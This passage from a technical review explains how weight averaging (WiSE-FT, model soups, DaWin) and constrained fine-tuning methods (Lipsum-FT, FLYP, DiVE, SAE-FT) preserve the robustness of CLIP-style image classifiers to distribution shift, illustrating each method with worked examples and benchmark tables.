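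Wortsman and colleagues also tested six shifts unrelated to ImageNet's variants. Compared with fine-tuning alone, averaging raised the score on shifted data by 3.5 points on FMoW's satellite images, 6.2 on iWildCam's animal photos, and about 2 on each of two re-collected versions of CIFAR-10. In-distribution scores fell by at most 0.3 points. For the other two test sets, which contain video frames, the team trained only the head. Averaging recovered 9.0 and 23.2 points, but the zero-shot model still scored highest. On the harder set, the zero-shot model scored 95.8%, compared with 66.5% after fine-tuning and 89.7% after averaging.

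### Could better training settings achieve the same?

Averaging worked better than gentler training in experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, although a low learning rate also keeps the model close to its starting point. They varied the learning rate, the number of epochs, the stopping point and the strength of a penalty on moving away from the zero-shot weights, then plotted each model's ImageNet accuracy against its accuracy under shift. None of these settings matched the best curve that varying α produced. Averaging removed the trade-off even for a model fine-tuned at the high learning rate that had harmed robustness most.

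The one alternative that reached the curve, an exponential moving average, also averages weights. It updates a running copy of the weights at each training step t by μ_t = β μ_{t−1} + (1 − β) θ_t. If the copy starts at the zero-shot weights, they still make up a share β^T of it after T steps, which is about 37% with β = 0.9999 and 10,000 steps. The result is the same as WiSE-FT with α = 1 − β^T, except that an average of the weights along the training run replaces the final fine-tuned weights.

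Averaging also makes experiments cheap. Testing another learning rate takes a new training run, while testing another α takes only a new evaluation.

### When only the head changes

The effect is easiest to understand under linear probing. Both models then use the same features g(x) and differ only in their heads, W₀ and W₁. The averaged model computes

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α) g(x)ᵀW₀ + α g(x)ᵀW₁.

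Averaging the heads gives exactly the same class scores as running both models and averaging their scores. Such a combination is an ensemble, and ensembles are usually more accurate than their members. For the large CLIP model with α = 0.8, the averaged head scored 85.3% on ImageNet and 74.8% under shift, compared with 85.2% and 72.6% for the probed head and 76.6% and 73.4% for the zero-shot head.

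Suppose that two models choose between "lemon" and "orange" for two pictures of lemons. The made-up scores below are in that order.

| Picture | Zero-shot scores | Fine-tuned scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 4, 5 | 8, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Sketch | 7, 3 | 4, 5 | 5.5, 4 |

Each model gets one picture wrong, and the average gets both right. With two classes and α = 0.5, the average gives the same answer as the model with the larger margin (the difference between its two scores). On the photograph, the fine-tuned model is right by 5 and the zero-shot model is wrong by 1. On the sketch, the zero-shot model is right by 4 and the fine-tuned model is wrong by 1. If the fine-tuned model had instead given the sketch scores of 2 and 8, it would have been wrong by 6, and the average would also be wrong, with scores of 4.5 and 5.5. Averaging therefore helps if the models make different mistakes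 and the model that is right has the larger margin.

Wortsman and colleagues found both conditions in CLIP. The zero-shot and probed models disagreed, with one of them correct, more often than two heads trained on different halves of ImageNet did. When the two models disagreed on an ImageNet picture, the average's prediction matched the probed model's more often, while on the shifted sets other than ImageNetV2 it matched the zero-shot model's more often. The mean margin was likewise larger for the probed model on ImageNet and for the zero-shot model under shift.

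Averaging two models' output scores can improve robustness even when the models were trained separately. An EfficientNet-B6 classifier alone reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 62.3% under distribution shift. Averaging its scores equally with those of zero-shot CLIP gave 86.2% and 75.9%. But the two architectures have no matching weights to average, so this ensemble has to run both networks on every image.

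### When all the weights change

After full fine-tuning, averaging weights is no longer the same as averaging scores, because a network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next. For example, a network with two weights, v and w, might output v·w·x for an input x. If one copy has v = w = 1 and another has v = w = −1, both output x, but their averaged weights are zero, so the averaged network outputs zero. Similarly, two real networks trained from different random weights can each perform well, while a network with their averaged weights does no better than an untrained one.

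Now suppose the pretrained network has v = w = 1, and fine-tuning moves it to v = 1.2 and w = 1.1. The outputs are x and 1.32x, which average 1.16x. The averaged weights, 1.1 and 1.05, give 1.155x, which is almost the same. The difference of 0.005x comes from a quarter of the product of the two changes (0.2 × 0.1 / 4), so it is tiny when both changes are small. More generally, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that the difference between averaging weights and averaging outputs shrinks with the square of the distance between the weights.

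Averaging two networks can work even when they are too far apart for this approximation to guarantee it, as long as error stays low along the straight line between them. This property is called linear mode connectivity. Frankle and colleagues observed it in networks that shared the early part of their training, and Neyshabur and colleagues observed it in two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. WiSE-FT extends these findings to the line between a pretrained network and a fine-tuned version of it.

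Wortsman and colleagues report two observations about the path, on ImageNet and all five shifted sets:

1. For every α, the averaged model is at least as accurate as the weighted average of the two accuracies, (1 − α) · acc(θ₀) + α · acc(θ₁).
2. For some α, it is at least as accurate as the better of the two models.

Picking one of the two models at random for each image would give, on average, the weighted average accuracy in the first observation. On ImageNet-A with α = 0.5, that would be about 71.6%, while the network with averaged weights scored 79.9%. The observations describe the path between the models but do not explain why accuracy rises along it. The team left open what determines the path's shape and how error on ImageNet is related to error under distribution shift.

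Averaging can also recover abilities that the fine-tuned model seems to have lost. In 2026, Onda and colleagues averaged the weights of a large CLIP-style model with those of a version fine-tuned on 200 bird species. Averaging raised accuracy from 71.6% to 82.3% on one test with bird species left out of the training, and from 91.1% to 91.5% on the trained species.

How similar are weight and score averaging in practice? Oh, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DaWin*, compared them on three fully fine-tuned CLIP models, choosing α by accuracy on held-out ImageNet images. Average accuracy on the shifted sets was:

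| Model | Averaged weights | Averaged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

Neither WiSE-FT nor an ensemble of the pretrained and fine-tuned models is consistently better. Much of WiSE-FT's benefit therefore seems to be the benefit of an ensemble, with half the compute needed to run one. A good explanation has to account for why these two models in particular combine so well.

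### Closeness to the centre of the fine-tuned weights

In *Model Stock*, Jang, Yun and Han (2024) propose a geometric explanation. They fine-tuned 50 copies of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with the same settings but different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training images. All the copies were almost exactly the same distance from their average, 13.13 units with a standard deviation of 0.004. They lie on a thin shell with that average at its centre, so averaging several copies gives weights closer to the centre.

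| Weights | Distance from the centre | ImageNet | Average of the shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 13.1 | 79.7 | 46.4 |
| Average of 2 | 9.2 | 80.2 | 47.8 |
| Average of 5 | 5.6 | 80.5 | 48.5 |
| Average of 50 | about 0 | 80.6 | 48.9 |

WiSE-FT can also move a model closer to the centre. The lines from the centre to the pretrained weights and to a fine-tuned model meet at nearly a right angle. If the angle were exactly right and the lines were 4 and 3 units long, the nearest point to the centre on the straight path between the two models would be at α = 0.64. It would be 2.4 units from the centre, compared with 3 for the fine-tuned model.

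Closeness to the centre explains the ImageNet results better than the results under shift. Jang and colleagues also averaged two of the 50 fine-tuned copies with the pretrained weights. The resulting model was 7.6 units from the centre, the average of all 50 copies, but scored 50.4% under shift, 1.5 points more than the centre did. On ImageNet it scored 80.3%, about what we would expect at that distance. The pretrained weights evidently contribute robustness that the centre lacks.

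### Cancelling errors that vary between runs

Ramé and colleagues explain weight averaging as an ensemble and split its expected squared error into four parts. For M models from repeated runs of one training procedure,

expected error = bias² + variance / M + covariance · (M − 1) / M + O(Δ²).

The bias is how far the average prediction over many runs is from the correct answer. The variance measures how much predictions differ between runs, and the covariance measures how much two runs err in the same direction. The last term depends on Δ, the largest distance from any model to the average, so it is small when the weights are close together. With a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, averaging two models reduces the combined contribution of variance and covariance to the error from 4 to 4/2 + 1/2 = 2.5. Averaging very many models would bring it close to 1 but would not change the bias.

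The decomposition predicts which shifts averaging can help with. Under simplifying assumptions, Ramé and colleagues show that variance grows as the test inputs become less like the training inputs, because the training data then constrain the predictions less. Averaging should therefore help when test images look unlike the training images, but not when a feature's relation to the label changes. In ColoredMNIST, for example, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label in training, but the relation is reversed in the test. Every run learns the same misleading relation, so the error is bias, and averaging failed there.

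DiWA (diverse weight averaging) averages the weights of models from separate runs with varied training settings, which lowers the covariance. On five benchmark datasets with ResNet-50 networks, mean accuracy under shift was 64.6% for one fine-tuned model and 67.1% for the weight-averaged model made from 60 runs. When the runs started from a probed head, the scores were 65.6% and 68.0%.

This theory assumes that all the models come from one training procedure, so it does not quite cover WiSE-FT. CLIP's pretraining and its fine-tuning on ImageNet use very different data, so the two models have different biases. If those biases point in opposite directions, averaging can reduce the bias as well. This may be why WiSE-FT gained more than 9 points under shift on ViT-B/16 by averaging only two models, while averaging 50 fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/32 gained 2.5 points.

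### Different unreliable features

An ensemble can also correct mistakes that both of its members make. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, found many images that WiSE-FT classified correctly although the zero-shot and fine-tuned models were both wrong. Choosing between the two models for each image could not correct these mistakes. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, there were more of these images than WiSE-FT's total gain in correct classifications over the better of the two models.

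They illustrate how this happens with dogs, cows and camels. In training, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have spotted fur and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. The test picture is a brown dog on grass. One model uses shape and background, and gives dog, cow and camel the scores (0.4, 0.6, 0). The other uses shape and fur, and gives (0.4, 0, 0.6). Both models are wrong, but the average of their scores is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which correctly ranks dog first. This works because both models use the reliable feature, shape, while their unreliable ("spurious") features support different wrong answers.

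In a simple version of the theory, each feature casts one vote for one of three classes. Each model has two reliable features, which always vote for the correct class, and three spurious ones. Suppose the shift makes each spurious feature vote for each of the two wrong classes with probability 0.3.

- In a single model, a particular wrong class wins outright only if all three spurious features vote for it, with probability 0.3³ = 2.7%.
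- If the two models share no features, their ensemble has four reliable and six spurious votes. The wrong class then needs all six spurious votes, or five with the sixth going to the other wrong class. The probability is 7 × 0.3⁶ = 0.5%.

Adding more unreliable features thus makes the ensemble more reliable, as long as the features are different. Lin and colleagues tested this by adding 32 coloured patches to images of handwritten digits, where each patch was a spurious clue to the digit. Under one level of shift, two separately trained networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs raised the score to 78.6%. With only one coloured patch, both networks learned the same clue, so averaging their outputs helped little.

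That last result reconciles this explanation with the failure on ColoredMNIST, which also has a single misleading colour. Averaging can help when misleading clues change their meaning, but only if the models rely on different clues. What Ramé and colleagues call variance may come partly from runs that happened to learn different spurious features. The evidence that this happens in CLIP is weaker than the evidence from coloured digits. It consists largely of the corrected pictures and of heat maps in which the zero-shot and fine-tuned models respond to different parts of an image.

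The theory also predicts that averaging works less well if one model is much more confident than the other, as in the lemon sketch with scores of 2 and 8. Lin and colleagues found that a fine-tuned ViT-B/16 was right on only 37% of ImageNet-A, though its average confidence exceeded 70%. They fine-tuned the model again with two techniques that reduce overconfidence. Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 for the correct class with, for example, 0.8 and spreads the rest over the other classes, and Mixup trains on blends of two pictures and their labels. Averaging this model with the zero-shot one raised accuracy under shift from 63.0% to 64.9%, with almost no change on ImageNet. The new fine-tuned model was also better by itself, which could have explained the gain. But scaling down the original fine-tuned model's weights before averaging gave nearly the same gain, so confidence seems to matter.

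### Averaging more models, or a different mixture for each image

Several later methods change which models enter the average, or how much each one counts. A "model soup" averages many models that started from the same weights but were trained with different settings. A uniform soup includes all of them. A greedy soup goes through them from best to worst on held-out in-distribution images and adds each one only if that raises accuracy on those images. Model Stock averages the pretrained weights with just two fine-tuned models. DaWin uses the same two models as WiSE-FT but chooses a separate α for each image. Oh and colleagues compared the methods on CLIP's ViT-B/32, whose zero-shot version scores 63.4% on ImageNet and 48.5% under shift.

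| Method | Fine-tuned models needed | ImageNet | Average of the shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 1 | 78.4 | 47.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 1 | 79.1 | 51.0 |
| Uniform soup | 48 | 79.8 | 52.1 |
| Greedy soup | 48 | 80.4 | 50.8 |
| Model Stock | 2 | 79.9 | 51.0 |
| DaWin | 1 | 78.7 | 54.4 |

The uniform soup does not include the pretrained model, yet it scored 5 points higher under shift than fine-tuning alone. That is twice the gain from averaging 50 models with different seeds, so varying the training settings probably helps make the models' mistakes more varied. The greedy soup did better than the uniform soup on ImageNet and worse under shift, as one might expect from choosing models by accuracy on ImageNet-like images.

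DaWin measures each model's uncertainty about an image x by the entropy H of its predicted probabilities, which is low when one class gets nearly all the probability. It then sets

α(x) = exp(−H₁(x)) / [exp(−H₀(x)) + exp(−H₁(x))],

where H₀ belongs to the zero-shot model and H₁ to the fine-tuned one. If H₀ = 2 and H₁ = 0.5, then α is 0.82 and the fine-tuned weights dominate. Building a new network for each image would be slow, so DaWin sorts the images into two to five groups with similar values of α and builds one network per group.

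Even the simpler rule of using whichever of the two models has the lower entropy scored 52.9% under shift, more than WiSE-FT, so entropy is a useful sign of which model to trust. Unlike the other methods, however, DaWin uses the whole unlabelled test set to group the images and, by default, to adjust α. A developer who has to classify images one at a time as they arrive could not use it in this form.

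*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) reweights the components of a single fine-tuned model's weights and then averages the result with the pretrained weights, which requires no additional training runs. On ViT-B/32, this gave better combinations of in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift than WiSE-FT alone on all five shifted datasets.

### Choosing α without shifted data

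The best α for ImageNet is usually too high for the shifted sets. For ViT-B/16, Wortsman and colleagues measured the highest ImageNet accuracy, 82.6%, at α between 0.65 and 0.75, where accuracy under shift was 59.8% to 61.4%. Accuracy under shift was highest at α = 0.40, at 63.5%. They recommend a default of α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. Here, that default gave 63.0% under shift, which is higher than a developer would have got by choosing α for ImageNet accuracy.

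The best α also depends on the kind of shift. For the large CLIP model, accuracy was highest with α around 0.25 on renditions and with α = 0.5 on ImageNetV2. With ViT-B/32, Oh and colleagues got an average accuracy of 55.0% on the shifted sets when they used each set's labels to pick its α, and 51.0% when they picked one α on ImageNet.

Some developers choose α using the same benchmarks they report. *ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026), which describes a model for finding clothes by text, defends this by arguing that tuning one number leaves little room for overfitting. That is reasonable, since choosing among ten values cannot fit much noise. But the chosen α suits the distribution shifts in those benchmarks, and a user's pictures may differ from the fine-tuning data in other ways.

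Model Stock avoids the choice by computing the mixture from the weights themselves. For each layer, let φ be the angle between the changes that two fine-tuning runs made. The average of the two runs then gets the share

t = 2 cos φ / (1 + cos φ),

and the pretrained weights get the rest. If the runs changed a layer in the same direction, φ is zero and the layer keeps its fine-tuned weights. At 60 degrees, a third of the mixture comes from the pretrained model. The formula finds the mixture closest to the centre, which is not necessarily the most robust one. *RoFt-Mol* (2025), a study of models for molecules, also gives each layer its own α but sets the values by validation loss. That adds flexibility, but if the validation examples resemble the training data, it has the same blind spot as choosing α on ImageNet.

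### When averaging does not help

Averaging fails if there is a barrier, meaning a steep rise in error, between the two models. Abdollahpourrostam, Sanyal and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024) found in *Unveiling CLIP Dynamics* that averaging helped CLIP models more under shift when there was no barrier. They also found lower errors under shift with smaller learning rates. In Ramé and colleagues' experiments, extreme training settings or different starting heads could make the average worse than the models in it. A developer can check for a barrier by measuring in-distribution accuracy at a few values of α, but a path without a barrier on ImageNet could still have one on sketches.

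The pretrained model must also be able to do the task to some degree. If it needs a new, untrained head, there is no working zero-shot model to average with. Lin and colleagues calculate that adding a model without any reliable features can make an ensemble worse than its better member. Results conflict on how good the pretrained model has to be. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that an equal mixture improved every fine-tuning method it tested on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong, but gave no benefit on iWildCam, where it is weak. Yet Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 points on iWildCam by averaging with a zero-shot model that scored only 15.5. They used a large CLIP model and plain fine-tuning, so model size or fine-tuning method may explain the difference.

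Averaging does not help with some kinds of shift. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) tested CLIP's ViT-B/16 on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes. WiSE-FT and ordinary fine-tuning both scored 0.00% on the altered versions of ImageNet and of every shifted set. The zero-shot model also had almost no resistance to such attacks, so averaging had no robustness to restore.

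Results in speech recognition are less encouraging than those in vision. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), the averaged recogniser had a word error rate of 8.71% on speech from a separate source, between the rates of the two models that were averaged (7.95% and 9.18%). *Speech-FT* (2025) found that averaging alone may not be enough for speech models, and that a more stable form of fine-tuning before averaging was critical for keeping their performance on other tasks.

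## Can the loss be prevented by constraining fine-tuning itself?

Weight averaging repairs a model after fine-tuning. Other methods try to limit the damage during training, most of them by adding a penalty to the loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ · R

R measures how far the model has moved from its zero-shot version, and λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes that movement. The methods differ mainly in whether R compares weights, outputs or features. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) instead replaces the cross-entropy with CLIP's pretraining loss. When CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet, the best of these methods keep average accuracy on shifted test sets above the zero-shot model's. Weight averaging does too, though its accuracy is slightly lower than theirs.

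### Holding the weights in place

L2-SP, a method from 2018, penalises the squared distance between the current weights θ and the pretrained weights θ₀:

R = ½ ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Each training step then pulls every weight back towards its pretrained value, in proportion to how far it has moved.

Projection sets a hard limit instead. In *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning* (2020), each layer has a maximum distance γ from its pretrained weights, and training moves the layer back whenever it goes further. A developer can leave more room in the layers that need to change, such as the early layers when a model pretrained on photographs has to classify paintings. Setting a good limit by hand for every layer is impractical, however. TPGM, the method of *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023), therefore learns the limits from validation data, and *Fast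 Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2023) learns them without a separate validation set. The rule for one layer is

θ_projected = θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) / max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖ / γ).

If a layer has moved 2 units and γ is 0.5, projection divides the layer's change by 4, leaving a quarter of it. This is weight interpolation with α = 0.25, so projecting a finished model amounts to weight averaging with a separate α for each layer.

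LoRA restricts the form of the change. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains only two narrow matrices, B and A, whose scaled product it adds:

W = W₀ + (s/r) · BA

Here r is the number of columns in B, and s is a fixed scale. For a 768 × 768 matrix and r = 8, the number of trainable parameters drops from 589,824 to 12,288. But LoRA does not limit the size of the change, because it puts no bound on the product BA. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, a CLIP ViT-B/32 fine-tuned with LoRA scored 72.8% on ImageNet and averaged 55.0% across a broad range of other test sets. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 74.9% and 56.6%.

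### Holding the outputs in place

Knowledge distillation trains one model to reproduce another's predicted probabilities. Here the zero-shot model is the teacher:

R = −Σ_k p⁰_k(x) · log p_k(x)

p⁰_k is the probability that the zero-shot model gives to class k, and p_k is the current model's. Adding this to the cross-entropy is the same as training on softened labels. Suppose that the zero-shot model gives a picture of a lemon 70% for "lemon" and 30% for "orange". With λ = 0.1, the target becomes (1 + 0.07) / 1.1 = 97.3% for "lemon" and 2.7% for "orange".

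CAR-FT, the context-aware method of Mao and colleagues, uses the same formula but replaces the class names with captions for contexts, such as styles and viewpoints. Fine-tuning can then change the model's prediction of whether a picture shows a lemon without penalty, but it is penalized for changing the prediction of whether the picture is a sketch.

Lipsum-FT, by Nam and colleagues, compares the image with random text. At every training step it draws M = 80 strings of eight random tokens, t₁ to t_M, and penalises changes in their match with the image:

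R = (1 / 2M) Σ_m (⟨h(t_m), g(x)⟩ − ⟨h(t_m), g₀(x)⟩)²

h is the frozen text encoder, g the image encoder in training and g₀ the pretrained image encoder. This directly limits the energy gap, which went with lower robustness in their earlier measurements.

### Six ways to fine-tune under one recipe

Nam and colleagues applied all these methods except LoRA to CLIP's ViT-B/16, which allows a fairly controlled comparison. The averages cover four shifted test sets for ImageNet and four for DomainNet.

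| Method | What it constrains | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average, ImageNet shifts | Average, DomainNet shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | no training | 68.2 | 76.3 | 52.1 | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | nothing | 82.8 | 68.5 | 39.2 | 57.1 | 54.7 |
| L2-SP | weights | 82.9 | 68.8 | 39.7 | 57.3 | 55.4 |
| TPGM | weights, by layer | 83.0 | 74.1 | 47.8 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
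| Distillation | class probabilities | 83.1 | 72.9 | 42.3 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| CAR-FT | context probabilities | 83.2 | 71.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 56.7 |
| Lipsum-FT | match with random text | 83.3 | 75.9 | 49.9 | 62.7 | 59.1 |

None of the constraints lowered ImageNet accuracy. On average, Lipsum-FT was the most robust, and it was also the best fine-tuned model at the other two model sizes. It still scored slightly below the zero-shot model on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Its average was higher than the zero-shot model's because of ImageNetV2 and the sketches, where even ordinary fine-tuning helped in this experiment.

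Most of Lipsum-FT's gain over CAR-FT on ImageNet-A comes from its penalty rather than its random text. Keeping CAR-FT's context captions but penalising squared changes in the scores, instead of changes in the probabilities, raised accuracy from 43.7% to 49.2%. Using random text as well added only 0.7 points. One likely reason is that probabilities stay the same when all the scores rise by the same amount, so CAR-FT does not penalise such changes.

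L2-SP had almost no effect, and a rough calculation suggests that its penalty was too weak. Nam and colleagues set λ to 0.0003. If the weights move 13 units, about the distance of Jang and colleagues' fine-tuned models from their centre, the penalty is 0.0003 × 13² / 2 = 0.025. Fine-tuning lowered the cross-entropy on held-out ImageNet images by 0.56, so a penalty that small would have done little to keep the weights near their pretrained values. With the larger ViT-L/14, the same λ raised accuracy under shift by 1.3 points.

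The optimiser may weaken the penalty further. Nam and colleagues used Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. The penalty's pull towards θ₀ is part of the gradient, so Adam shrinks it most for the weights with the largest gradients.

A stronger penalty would still treat every direction of change alike, and the total distance the weights move is a poor guide to the harm fine-tuning does. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, ordinary fine-tuning moved the weights by 38% of their original length and lowered average accuracy on eight other tasks by 2 points. PMG-AFT, a method that trains on adversarial images, moved them by only 13% but lowered that average by 14 points.

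### Keeping the pretraining loss

Ordinary fine-tuning ignores CLIP's text encoder after using it to build the starting head. FLYP, the method of *Finetune like you pretrain*, continues to train both encoders:

1. Turn each training label into a caption, such as "a photo of a lemon".
2. Apply the contrastive loss from pretraining, which matches each image in the batch with its caption.
3. After training, classify images with the caption vectors from the updated text encoder.

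This copies the pretraining loss even where that loss fits badly. If a batch contains two images of lemons, their captions are identical, but the loss treats each image and the other's caption as a mismatch. With batches of 512 images and 1,000 equally common classes, about 40% of images share a batch with another image of their class.

FLYP nevertheless scored above ordinary fine-tuning in the comparisons on ImageNet's shifted sets. *Finetune like you pretrain* calls explaining this an open challenge. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Morelli and colleagues report that FLYP averages 60.6% on four shifted sets, and Suzuki and colleagues report 60.7%. But ordinary fine-tuning averages 59.1% in one paper and 55.3% in the other, so FLYP appears to gain either 1.5 points or more than 5.

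A constraint does not have to refer to the pretrained model. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) adds a penalty that favours simpler functions and reports higher accuracy on ImageNet and all five shifted sets. This result seems to conflict with the idea that neural networks lose robustness because they prefer simple features, although a simple function is not the same as a simple visual feature.

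### Moving all the vectors together

DiVE (difference vector equalization), which Suzuki and colleagues published in 2025, adds a geometric constraint to FLYP. A difference vector records how fine-tuning has moved one input's vector:

u(x) = g(x) − g₀(x) for an image x

v(t) = h(t) − h₀(t) for a caption t

The subscript 0 again marks the pretrained encoders. DiVE lets these vectors be nonzero but pushes them to be equal. If every image and caption moves by the same vector m, the distance between any two of them stays the same, because m cancels:

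(g₀(x₁) + m) − (g₀(x₂) + m) = g₀(x₁) − g₀(x₂)

The method measures the difference vectors on a reference set of 3 million captioned web images, so it constrains the model on far more varied pictures than ImageNet's. It uses two penalties:

- The average vector loss is ‖u(x) − m‖² + ‖v(t) − m‖², averaged over the batch, where m is a running average of the difference vectors.
- The pairwise vector loss is ‖u(x) − v(t)‖², which keeps each image in step with its own caption.

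For example, if one image moves by (0.1, 0) and another by (0, 0.1), their average movement is (0.05, 0.05). The squared distance between each image's movement and this average is 0.005, so each image adds 0.005 to the first loss. If both had moved by (0.1, 0.1), the loss would be zero.

DiVE scored 82.5% on ImageNet and averaged 63.2% on five shifted sets, compared with 82.2% and 59.5% for FLYP. Either penalty alone gave most of the gain on the shifted sets, with averages of 62.9% and 62.6%. Shrinking the reference data from 3 million captioned pictures to 8,000 lowered the average to 60.6%.

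Suzuki and colleagues argue that DiVE works better than forcing the difference vectors to be zero because it leaves the model more freedom. SnD, which penalises any movement of the image vectors, averaged 60.7%. However, they weighted SnD's penalty at 1 and DiVE's at 1,000. They report that a larger weight for SnD severely reduced ImageNet accuracy, but give no figures. DiVE's difference vectors were only about 0.0001 to 0.001 long, compared with a length of one for the image vectors, so in practice DiVE also kept the image vectors almost unchanged.

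### Reusing the features that were already active

SAE-FT, by Morelli and colleagues (2026), tries to control which visual concepts change. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. For ViT-B/16, the dictionary has 2,048 directions and each image may use 16 of them. The autoencoder computes

s = TopK(W_e r) and r̃ = W_d s,

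where r is the image's feature vector, TopK keeps the 16 largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and r̃ is the reconstruction. Training makes r̃ as close to r as possible. The hope is that each column of W_d then stands for a recognisable concept, such as "ladder" or "red paint".

Morelli and colleagues train the autoencoder on the zero-shot model's features, without labels, and freeze it. Fine-tuning then adds two penalties to the cross-entropy. Let Δr be the change in an image's feature vector and Δs the change in its dictionary entries. The first penalty is ‖Δr − W_d Δs‖², which discourages changes that the dictionary cannot express. The second is

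(1/p) Σ_k (1 − m_k) |s_k|,

where p is the size of the dictionary, s_k is the new strength of entry k, and m_k is 1 if the entry was active before fine-tuning and 0 if it was not.

Suppose an image of a pirate ship starts with "schooner" at strength 5 and "pirate ship" at 4. Fine-tuning can change these to 3 and 6 without adding to the second penalty. If it instead replaces "schooner" with a new entry for "waves" at strength 3, that entry adds 3/p to the penalty. In one real case, the zero-shot model labelled a pirate ship a schooner, and SAE-FT corrected the label by raising the strength of the pirate-ship entry above that of the schooner entry.

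The autoencoder can also measure how models differ. This table compares each model with the zero-shot model using CKA (which equals 1 when two models have the same pattern of similarities between images), the share of variance that the dictionary fails to explain, and the share of active entries that stay active.

| Model | CKA with zero-shot | Unexplained variance | Entries kept |
|---|---|---|---|
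| Zero-shot | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Penalty on ‖Δr‖² | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 78% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the dictionary reconstructs the features less accurately than using their average would. SAE-FT preserves the most concepts, but the much simpler penalty on ‖Δr‖² preserves the overall geometry just as well.

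These accuracies are for CLIP's ViT-B/16. CaRot and StarFT both extend FLYP. CaRot also trains the model to match a running average of itself, and StarFT uses prompts with misleading details to keep the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the zero-shot model's.

| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of four shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 59.5 |
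| FLYP | 82.6 | 71.4 | 48.5 | 60.6 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 76.2 | 51.3 | 63.7 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 78.7 | 52.2 | 64.4 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 77.7 | 53.7 | 64.4 |
| Penalty on ‖Δr‖² | 82.8 | 78.6 | 52.4 | 64.5 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 78.5 | 52.6 | 64.6 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 77.3 | 54.9 | 64.7 |

The last five methods are within 0.3 points of one another under shift. SAE-FT's lead over the plain penalty on features is no larger than the variation between its runs, and Morelli and colleagues describe the gain as marginal. They see the method's main benefit as showing which concepts fine-tuning changes. WiSE-FT is as robust as the others even though averaging changes the features much more, so robustness does not seem to require keeping the original features almost intact.

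The table combines scores from different papers, so the comparison is imperfect. Morelli and colleagues copied the scores of FLYP, CaRot, WiSE-FT and StarFT from earlier papers, and DiVE's come from Suzuki and colleagues. The two groups list identical zero-shot scores on these sets, so the starting model is probably the same, although Suzuki and colleagues describe their model as trained on different data.

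### What remains after weight averaging

Weight averaging takes so little compute that a constrained method is worth the effort only if it beats averaging as well as ordinary fine-tuning. In experiments by Nam and colleagues, Lipsum-FT scored 5.6 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning under shift. Averaging the ordinary fine-tuned model with the zero-shot model at α = 0.7 gave 82.8% on ImageNet and 62.2% under shift, close to Lipsum-FT's 83.3% and 62.7%. When they averaged each fine-tuned model with the zero-shot model so that both scored 80.9% on ImageNet, Lipsum-FT was 0.4 points better under shift. On DomainNet, at almost equal in-distribution accuracy, it was 0.2 points worse.

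DiVE's lead over FLYP shrank from 3.7 points to 1.2 after Suzuki and colleagues averaged each model with the pretrained weights. TPGM's separate limits added little, since averaging with a single α between 0.7 and 0.8 would give about the same scores. Constraints and averaging apparently recover much of the same robustness.

The constrained methods keep more in-distribution accuracy than averaging does. At its highest ImageNet accuracy, 82.6%, Wortsman and colleagues' averaged ViT-B/16 scored at most 61.4% on the five shifted sets, while DiVE scored 63.2% on them with an ImageNet accuracy of 82.5%. On SigLIP 2, the newer model that ordinary fine-tuning harmed so much, SAE-FT scored 85.3% on ImageNet and 73.0% under shift, compared with 84.8% and 72.8% for averaging.

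Differences this small could also come from how researchers chose the settings. Morelli and colleagues used a penalty strength of 70 for SAE-FT. A strength of 50 scored 0.3 points higher on ImageNet and 0.3 points lower under shift, so they may have considered the shifted results, which a developer would not have. The size of the dictionary matters more. Other sizes lowered average shifted accuracy by about 2 to 4 points, although Morelli and colleagues did not retune the penalties for them. Suzuki and colleagues chose DiVE's penalty strength using the same ImageNet images they used to report in-distribution accuracy. Their ImageNet score is therefore slightly optimistic, but they did not use shifted data to make the choice.

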